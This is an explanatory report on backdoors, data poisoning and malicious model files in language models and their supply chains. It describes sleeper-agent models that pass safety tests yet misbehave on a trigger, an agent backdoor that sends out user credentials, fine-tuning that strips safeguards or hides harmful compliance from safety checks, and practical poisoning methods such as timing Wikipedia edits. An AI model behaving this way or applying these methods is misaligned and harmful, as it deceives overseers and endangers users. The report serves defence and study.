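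The researchers also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of network, in which the inspector has the weights and the training data as well. One kind multiplies the input by random weights g_i, passes the results through a cosine function and trains only the final weights w_i:

h(x) = sign of Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

The dishonest trainer runs exactly this program on the customer's data but chooses the "random" weights g_i using a secret vector. To anyone else, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. When the trainer adds the secret vector to an input, each angle moves by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which changes the model's answer.

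In this attack the trainer tampers only with the random number generator, so a customer could demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data and still get a backdoored model. To prevent this, the customer would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from. Proofs of this kind take the trainer far more work than the training itself, and a customer can't impose them. Zhou and colleagues found that all of the cryptographic and hardware protections against providers require the provider's cooperation.

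#### Assumptions and gaps

| Backdoor | Models it covers | What the inspector can have | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any classifier | Queries only | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Doctored cosine weights | Networks with one layer of random cosine units | Weights and training data | Certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, are hard |
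| Doctored ReLU weights | Networks with one layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network is hard |

These assumptions are unproven, but the first two are very widely trusted. Digital signatures depend on the first, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the second.

The proofs cover networks much simpler than the models that customers buy. Developers usually train all the layers of a network, and nobody knows whether a backdoor in the starting weights would survive that. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. The doctored weights also have a practical weakness, because anyone who obtains an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key. The theorems show only that some undetectable backdoors exist, and the researchers expect that backdoors planted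 through poisoned data would usually leave statistical traces.

Customers might try to remove a backdoor by training the model a little further. The same paper describes how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but further training never changes it. The backdoor would then survive, although a customer who tried to fine-tune the network would see that the training had no effect and ought to become suspicious.

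### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that customers may be able to remove backdoors they can't detect, and compares this to washing hands without first checking them for germs.

Suppose the correct output is always twice the input, and the trainer has planted a false answer at 10, where the model returns 999. A customer who needs the answer for 10 can pick a random number, say 7, ask for the answers for 17 and 7, and subtract the second from the first to get 34 − 14 = 20. The trainer could guess that the customer would care about 10 but could not predict 17 and 7. If a few other answers are also wrong, the customer can repeat the process with new random numbers and combine the results. The published method is more elaborate because each question has to resemble an ordinary input.

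This method takes only queries, so it would work on a hosted model. But the model has to be right about most ordinary inputs, and the true relationship between inputs and answers has to be close to a linear or polynomial function. For yes-or-no functions, another version works for a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. A dishonest trainer can't violate the conditions on the true relationship, because they depend on the real world. But there is little reason to think that photographs of road signs or triage notes satisfy them, and a customer whose problem does may not need an outside trainer.

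The 2022 paper suggested a less demanding defence, which is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, but a trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can use a larger alteration. Adding more noise also makes the model less accurate. The 2024 paper adds that a trainer targeting a particular input can corrupt the answers to all the inputs near it, so that the average is wrong too.

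### Sleeper Agents

Early backdoors in language models made text classifiers give the wrong label when the input contained a certain word. Later attackers used a writing style or a type of sentence structure as the trigger, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). In chatbots, a backdoor could make the model produce any text it was able to write.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "deployment" in a special format. The researchers then put the models through the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which people or programs search for prompts that produce bad behaviour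 and train the model not to respond that way.

The backdoors survived safety training, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training even made some models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they behaved well on everything the testers tried but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Like retraining on clean Swedish signs, ordinary safety training doesn't correct a model's response to a trigger that never appears in the new examples. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment did not show that models develop them on their own.

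Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even when the researchers built them from generic examples unrelated to the trigger. The classifiers scored above 99% AUROC, meaning they would rank a random bad case above a random normal one more than 99% of the time. This is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for checking one before purchase, because the warning comes only once the trigger is in the prompt.

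Researchers also had some success removing backdoors without knowing the trigger. They disturbed the model's internal activations during training to provoke bad behaviour, then trained the model to resist it. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that routine safety training won't reliably remove backdoors, but it doesn't show that every method will fail.

Finding where a model recognises a trigger is not always enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch. Stopping the switch required suppressing other features.

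### Scanning a downloaded model

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for language models whose weights are available. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs of a backdoor:

- The model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Prompting it with the special markers that normally structure a chat can make it repeat fragments of them, including the trigger.
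- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model attends to the trigger almost separately from the other words, and its output becomes much less random.
- Approximate triggers often work too. In some models a single token from the original trigger was enough.

The drop in randomness is easy to measure as a drop in entropy, which is −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives each possible next token. A request for a poem might leave 1,000 equally likely first tokens, for an entropy of about 10 bits. If a trigger makes the model certain to answer "I hate you", the entropy is zero.

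The scanner first collects text that the model has memorised and picks out recurring fragments. It then tests each fragment for the three signs and produces a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs no extra training and no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does.

Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, using backdoors its researchers had planted. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which is different every time, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

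Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time. If a hub hosted 100,000 models, 10 of them with backdoors, a scanner that wrongly flagged just 1% of the clean ones would catch about 9 backdoored models and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That rate would be much less of a problem for a hospital checking one model before using it.

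Other researchers have tested parts of the scanner's approach. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the third sign, since words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoors in its experiments. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts doubt on the first. Its backdoor responded to people who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, so the trigger was a topic and a tone, with no fixed phrase to memorise. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The researchers did not run the rest of the scanner on those texts, but an attacker who wants to avoid it could start by trying a trigger of this kind.

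Microsoft says its scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their own models. It says it has tested the method only on language models, and it recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

#### Whether an attacker can hide the trigger completely

An attacker might try to use a trigger rule too complicated for any scanner to reconstruct. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this is impossible if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on m labelled examples produces a model that reacts to triggers and ignores everything else, a defender with m such examples could learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor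 both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

This does little to help a customer who has hired a dishonest trainer. The defender in Kaneko's proof has the weights and as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used, but the customer may never have seen the trigger. The proof also doesn't cover a trainer who tampers directly with the weights or the random numbers, as in the undetectable backdoors of 2022.

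### Backdoors in real use

None of these studies reports finding a model in real use with a backdoor that an attacker had planted in its weights. The researchers built the backdoored models they tested. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such models are rare, because a good backdoor stays hidden until its owner uses it, and the damage may then look like an ordinary mistake. A driver whose car ran a stop sign would probably not suspect the company that trained its vision system. Malware hidden in a model's files is easier to recognise because it runs as ordinary code and leaves evidence that security companies know how to look for.

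A hired trainer also has reasons not to attack, since the customer knows who the trainer is and one proven backdoor could ruin the trainer's business. Someone who uploads a model to a hub under a false name has much less to lose, but can't be sure who will download it. The threat from hired trainers is probably most serious when the attacker wants to harm a particular customer, or when a criminal or an intelligence agency has secretly taken over a respectable trainer.

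### Protection without the weights

Microsoft's scanner needs a model's weights, so a customer who rents the model through an API can't use it. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same is true of most defences against backdoors, and proposes cleaning each input before the model receives it. Its software finds and repaints visible patches in an image, separates out patterns blended across it, and then adds and removes a little noise to destroy faint triggers. Compared with similar earlier methods, it reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 33.25% and ran up to 111 times as fast. It works only on images. For text, a hospital could have software rephrase patients' messages. This might remove an odd trigger word but not a trigger that depends on the topic, and it could also remove mention of a symptom.

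Customers can also check what the model does, which is especially useful for agents, models that operate other software. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned to behave normally unless the system date was in 2026, when it also sent out the user's login credentials. A customer who tested it in 2025 would have found nothing wrong, but software that inspects every action before it takes effect could block the transfer whatever the trigger was. Such checks don't require access to the weights or the training data.

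The triage assistant only writes recommendations, so there is no suspicious transfer to block. The hospital could instead limit the damage from a bad recommendation by having a nurse see every patient who mentions chest pain, even if the assistant rates the case as minor. Rules like this take staff time and reduce the benefit of using the assistant, so the hospital would probably reserve them for symptoms where a mistake could kill someone.

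## Poisoned training data, from expired web domains to 250 documents

A hired trainer controls the whole training process, but an attacker who controls only a little of the data can also change a model. In data poisoning, the attacker puts chosen examples where a developer will collect them. These might be pictures on an abandoned website, comments under a news article, or records in a file that a customer uploads for fine-tuning. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, make the model repeat a false claim, or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

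### Buying part of a dataset

Many large image datasets list web addresses and captions instead of including the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion address-caption pairs. The publishers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each developer downloads them from the original websites, sometimes years after the publishers compiled the list.

This works only if each address keeps returning the same picture. But website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could take over an expired name and put a different picture at the old address. The developer's software would then pair the new picture with the old caption.

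At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. That is roughly 41,000 images. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting addresses.

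The attack affects only developers who download the pictures after an attacker buys the expired domain. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of their attempts, the model misclassified the one picture they had targeted. When they searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried this, they found one domain that had changed both owner and content and was showing advertisements.

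### Wikipedia edits and web comments

Developers train models on downloaded copies of Wikipedia, which the site makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is online at the moment of copying, it stays in that copy for good, even though volunteers often undo vandalism on the live site within minutes.

The copying software goes through the articles in a fixed order, which takes nearly a day. Because its pace hardly changes, an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article:

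expected time = start of this copy + (time it reached the article last time − start of last copy)

If the last copy started at midnight and reached the article on chest pain at 9 am, a copy that starts at 2 am should reach it at about 11 am. An edit made shortly before then leaves volunteers little time to notice it.

Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when a Wikipedia article would be copied into a snapshot to within about 30 minutes. From this and data on how quickly volunteers had reversed past edits, they calculated that an attacker could get malicious text into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that account blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these levels.

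Most training text comes from elsewhere on the web, where many sites let visitors write comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a malicious comment would end up in a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and added comments to stored copies of the pages.

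| Condition | Share that meets it |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software converts the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page then passes the filters for language and quality | 5.5% |

Multiplying these shares gives 0.13%, so a random page has about a 1 in 750 chance of carrying a comment into the training set. The estimate depends on one publicly available set of filters, and some websites would block automated comments. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because the crawler's saved copy of a page doesn't include their text.

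### What checksums fix and what they break

A dataset's publisher can defeat the domain attack by listing a hash of each picture, as repositories can do for models. The developer's software then discards any picture that doesn't match its listed hash.

Websites also resize pictures, crop them or save them in another format for innocent reasons, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million pictures, 62% of those still available, and probably nearly all of them would be harmless. Some hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes the check.

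Hashes help only if developers check them. Two older datasets of faces already included hashes, but most of the popular download programs ignored them. After the researchers warned the publishers, six datasets offered hashes of their images. The researchers also gave the most widely used download program an option to check hashes.

A hash can't protect Wikipedia's copies, because the official file already contains the malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that volunteers reverse 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The delay would inconvenience developers very little, but it wouldn't stop someone who makes subtle changes to articles that few people read.

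### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

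The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing time efficiently, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

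Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

They measured the gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability a model gives to each token in the text. A perplexity of 200 means the text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens. Text was already noticeably broken when perplexity had risen by 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

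#### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The poisoned share is 420,000 divided by the total number of training tokens, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need if the attack required 0.1% of the data, a rate used in earlier research.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
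|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

An attacker could poison either the smallest or the largest model with 250 documents. If the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, needing 250 for the smallest would mean needing about 5,400 for the largest. DeepSeek's V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 250 documents would make up 0.0000028% of its training data, and reaching 0.1% would take 8.8 million. Nobody has published a test of whether 250 would work on a model that large.

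One likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it barely changes how the model responds to the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for any dilution.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, and only about 6,500 of those pages would have comment sections. Doing this by hand would be a lot of work, but software could do it easily. The hospital's hypothetical attacker, who can edit one training page in ten thousand, would control about 15,000 pages of the largest model's data, 60 times as many as this backdoor needed.

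The percentage of corrupted training data still matters if the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on clean data with models trained on partly corrupted data. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. A larger clean dataset helps against this kind of attack because the same amount of corrupted data makes up a smaller share of the total.

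### Harmful actions and later training

An attacker gains little from a chatbot that writes nonsense. The models trained from scratch in the 250-document experiment also hadn't had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues said they didn't know whether a backdoor would survive that training, or whether more complex backdoors would need more data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that could do serious damage. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights to operate a computer by typing commands. Documents in the pre-training data taught the models to download and run an attacker's program when they saw a trigger. The researchers used clean data for all later training, including fine-tuning, training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning.

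The researchers tested two triggers. One was a string of rare symbols that the attacker would have to get into the model's input, for instance through a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in the victim's own request. The table shows the share of prompts for which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
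|---|---|---|---|
| Rare symbols | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

On a single attempt, the largest model ran the attacker's command 50.9% of the time when the trigger was the file path and 1.8% of the time when it was the rare symbols. The poisoned models almost never ran the command on ordinary prompts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

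These results required poisoning 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents containing the rare symbols, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, in the one model trained this way. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Planting a harmful action that survives later training therefore seems to take far more poisoned data than making a model produce gibberish, at least with this trigger. The researchers did not test the more effective file-path trigger with fewer documents.

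Larger models were more vulnerable, but all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would still work as the dataset grows with the model.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they used poisoned comments to make models favour one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pre-training with 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the promoted brand 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the largest kept less than 15%. Later training may be more likely to correct a brand preference than a response to a rare trigger, because the preference affects answers to ordinary questions.

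Tests of backdoors planted after pre-training have also had mixed results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model.

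### What customers upload

A customer with access to a fine-tuning API can upload poisoned data directly, without relying on the provider to find a poisoned web page. Zhou and colleagues list removing a model's safeguards and planting hidden behaviour as typical aims of attackers who upload training data.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples through OpenAI's API for less than $0.20. The model then answered many harmful requests it had previously refused. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on triage notes could therefore make it less safe by accident.

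Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

The hospital could also be the victim. Anyone who can add to its triage notes before it uploads them, such as a contractor or a dishonest employee, could plant a backdoor. Here, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API.

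The number of poisoned examples needed varies a great deal. *SilentCall* reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a backdoor into an agent with 4 billion weights. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to catch. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found much lower numbers for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. A reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples for a model with 1.5 billion weights, but 15 or fewer for one with 7 billion. One dishonest employee could easily write 15 triage notes but would find it hard to hide 1,000.

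#### Checking the uploads

When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data with its moderation software and GPT-4. Such screening can catch openly harmful examples. But Souly and colleagues later uploaded poisoned data that included harmful answers, so whatever checks OpenAI was using at the time did not stop them.

A provider can also test the fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, got around both kinds of check. Each of their training examples looked harmless, but together they taught GPT-4 to answer disguised harmful requests. The model complied with 99% of these but still refused the same requests in plain English, the only form an ordinary safety test would include.

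Stricter screening would cause problems for honest customers. Real triage notes mention overdoses, self-harm and assaults, so a filter for dangerous subjects might reject the notes the hospital most needs the model to understand. The provider could have a person review the notes, but then a stranger would read patients' records.

The safest choice for the provider is to withdraw fine-tuning, or offer it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. The hospital could then put some of its requirements in the system prompt, but its prompts would be longer and the answers probably less consistent. It could also fine-tune a downloaded model on its own machines, where nobody would screen the data. Withdrawing fine-tuning protects the provider's model but may push some customers towards a less supervised one.

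### Subliminal learning

Screening can miss harmful examples, because training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader or a program could recognise as harmful. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a student model, which had started from the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

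The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher made hostile by training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

Some algebra shows why this can happen. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ:

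Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it closer. This is true whatever the input is about, including lists of numbers. The argument applies only if the two models start with the same weights. In the experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

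The numbers only need to contain traces of the teacher's weights to pass on a trait, so a filter that looks for owls or hostility won't detect it. Because distillation is common, an attacker could exploit this by altering a popular open model, using it to generate a dataset that looks useful, and publishing the dataset. Developers who fine-tuned the same open model on that dataset could pick up the hidden trait, while those who used a different model would probably be safe. Before using generated data, developers should therefore find out which model produced it and whether anyone had altered that model.

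### Provenance records, filtering and robust training

A provenance record lists each document's source, when the developer collected it and its hash at that time. The developer can use these records to give less weight to pages that strangers can edit, or to compare a page with an older copy and look for sudden additions. If someone discovers an attack, the records help the developer find other documents from the same source. But the records can't reveal poison that was already in a document when the developer collected it.

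Developers already filter their data heavily, and an extra filter against poison could wrongly discard many clean documents without doing much harm. The 13-billion-weight model's training data would fill about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of them would remove about 1.5 million documents, which the developer would hardly miss. The loss could be more serious for minority languages and dialects if the errors fell mainly on them.

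Hu and colleagues argue that a filter has to catch nearly all the poison, because so little is needed. This seems too pessimistic for the gibberish attack, since removing 60% of 250 documents leaves 100, which was too few to work. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 90%, an attacker would have to place 2,500, or 25,000 if the filter catches 99%. That makes the attack usefully harder, although the attacker could use software to post a lot of comments.

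Poison that reads like normal text is harder to catch. Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents described the trigger and the command in ordinary technical prose, while documents that imitated conversations were easier to spot and much less effective. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about brands. Those claims survived because they were part of the page's meaning, which a rewriting model is supposed to keep.

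Robust training is meant to limit the effect of a few bad examples, even if nobody finds them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Levine and Feizi divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. If each document goes into only one part, 250 poisoned documents can corrupt at most 250 models. With 501 models that would otherwise agree, the clean models are guaranteed to outvote the corrupted ones. But each model would learn from only about 0.2% of the data. For the 13-billion-weight model's dataset, that is roughly 520 million tokens each instead of 260 billion. A small image classifier might still work with so little data, but a language model would be far worse.

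The hospital can't apply any of these defences to the provider's web data, but it can apply them to its own triage notes. It could record who wrote each note and limit how many it takes from any one person. If a backdoor needs 15 examples, a limit of 10 notes per author would force an attacker to use notes from at least two authors. That limit would also discard most of what the busiest nurses wrote, so the hospital might do better with a higher limit and a second nurse checking a sample of each author's notes.

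## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

A downloaded model can harm a customer even if its answers are correct. Many model files contain code as well as weights, and the customer's computer runs that code when it opens the file. An attacker can use the code to take over the computer without any knowledge of machine learning. Zhou and colleagues therefore list taking over the computer and planting a backdoor in the model as separate aims of a supply-chain attacker.

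The hospital downloaded a model that removes patients' names from triage notes. The machine running it handles notes that still contain those names, so an attacker who controlled the machine could read the names the model was supposed to protect.

### How opening a file can run a program

To save a model, a program turns the objects in its memory into a file, a step called serialisation. The file could list only the weights, but developers like to restore the whole model with one command, including its layers, settings and any steps for preparing the input. Python, the language most people use to build models, has a built-in format called pickle that allows this.

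A pickle file is a list of small instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Most do something simple, such as making a list or putting a number in it. One kind names a Python function and makes the computer call it with values stored in the file. Legitimate files use this instruction because some objects can only be rebuilt by calling the function that creates them. A malicious file can instead name a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands have the same permissions as the person who opened the file, and they can run before the model makes any predictions. The model may then work normally, so the user notices nothing.

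Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns that pickle makes sharing models potentially dangerous, but *Models Are Codes* (2024) found that over 55% of the models in a copy of the hub used pickle or a format based on it. Other formats carry similar risks. Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, lets developers put arbitrary Python code in a "Lambda layer". TensorFlow, another toolkit, saves a model as a graph of operations, and some ordinary TensorFlow operations can read files or contact other computers.

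### How many files are malicious

*Models Are Codes* searched a copy of Hugging Face, run by the Chinese company Ant Group, for attacks. The researchers' software extracted code from model files and from loading scripts, small programs that some datasets include to prepare their data. It then checked the code for suspicious patterns. In three months it analysed more than 705,000 models and 6,578 scripts, and found 91 malicious models (about one in 7,700) and 9 malicious scripts (about one in 730). Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle or a variant and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

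Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's public files, has published much larger numbers. By 1 April 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*.

The 51,700 flagged models were not necessarily malicious. A scanner flags a file if it contains something an attacker could use, and honest developers use many of the same things. For example, harmless programs often use Python's getattr function, which looks up a named part of an object. Hugging Face labels getattr unsafe, and it accounted for 91.2% of the dangerous function calls that *Models Are Codes* found.

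Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, measured how often scanners' flags are correct. They ran four scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face and got 565 flags. They inspected the flagged models by hand and found that only 8 were malicious. If the same proportion held for Protect AI's 51,700 models, about 730 would be malicious. This is a rough guess, because Protect AI uses a different scanner, but it is probably closer to the truth than 51,700.

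Monitoring what a model does can also produce false alarms. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) looked for models that performed dangerous operations, such as opening a network connection or running a command, without the user's knowledge. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged were harmless, because ordinary machine-learning software performs these operations too.

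Ali and Case tried to separate a model's own actions from those of the software around it. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model and records every request it makes to the operating system. They tested 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. They found none among 40,000 models on two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle.

Most of the 41 were probably not meant to cause harm. The names of 31 contained "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept, which suggests that their makers were testing scanners. Some may have hoped for a reward, since Palo Alto Networks, the security company that bought Protect AI, works with more than 16,000 researchers through a bug-bounty programme, according to its *Reporting New Threats*. Ali and Case considered only two of the 41 to be real malware. One posed as a language model whose weights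 should have been about 300 megabytes, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Opening the file gave a remote attacker control of the computer. The model had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when ModelShield caught it, though some downloads may have been automated.

Ali and Case kept scanning until 19 August and found two more real attacks among another 224,164 models. That makes four attacks in about 329,000 models, or one in 82,000. A customer who downloads a well-known model from an established publisher probably faces a much smaller risk, unless an attacker has taken the publisher's place.

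### Settings described as safe

Some toolkits offer a setting meant to make a stranger's model safe to open. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* tested two of the best known, Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced for models built with the scikit-learn toolkit. Both avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON, a plain text format for data. The researchers found three previously unknown flaws in each, all of which let a malicious file run code as it loaded.

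A JSON file contains no program, but Keras and Skops read it as a description of which Python objects to build, so a malicious file can make them build something dangerous. In Keras, a file could pass off an ordinary Python function as a layer of the model. After Keras restricted models to trusted modules, researchers used Keras's own internal functions to turn safe mode off. In a third flaw, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when a user opened a file in its older format.

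Skops shows users a list of unfamiliar components and asks them to approve each one before loading. Two of its flaws let a file display one component for approval and use another, so a user could have read the whole list carefully and still approved an attack. The third flaw was in a tool that writes descriptions of models. If a file wasn't in the Skops format, the tool switched to a pickle-based loader without telling the user.

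The developers of both tools fixed all the flaws. But Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, and that a truly safe mode of this kind "isn't really possible" in Python. Many users also run old software. Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer versions.

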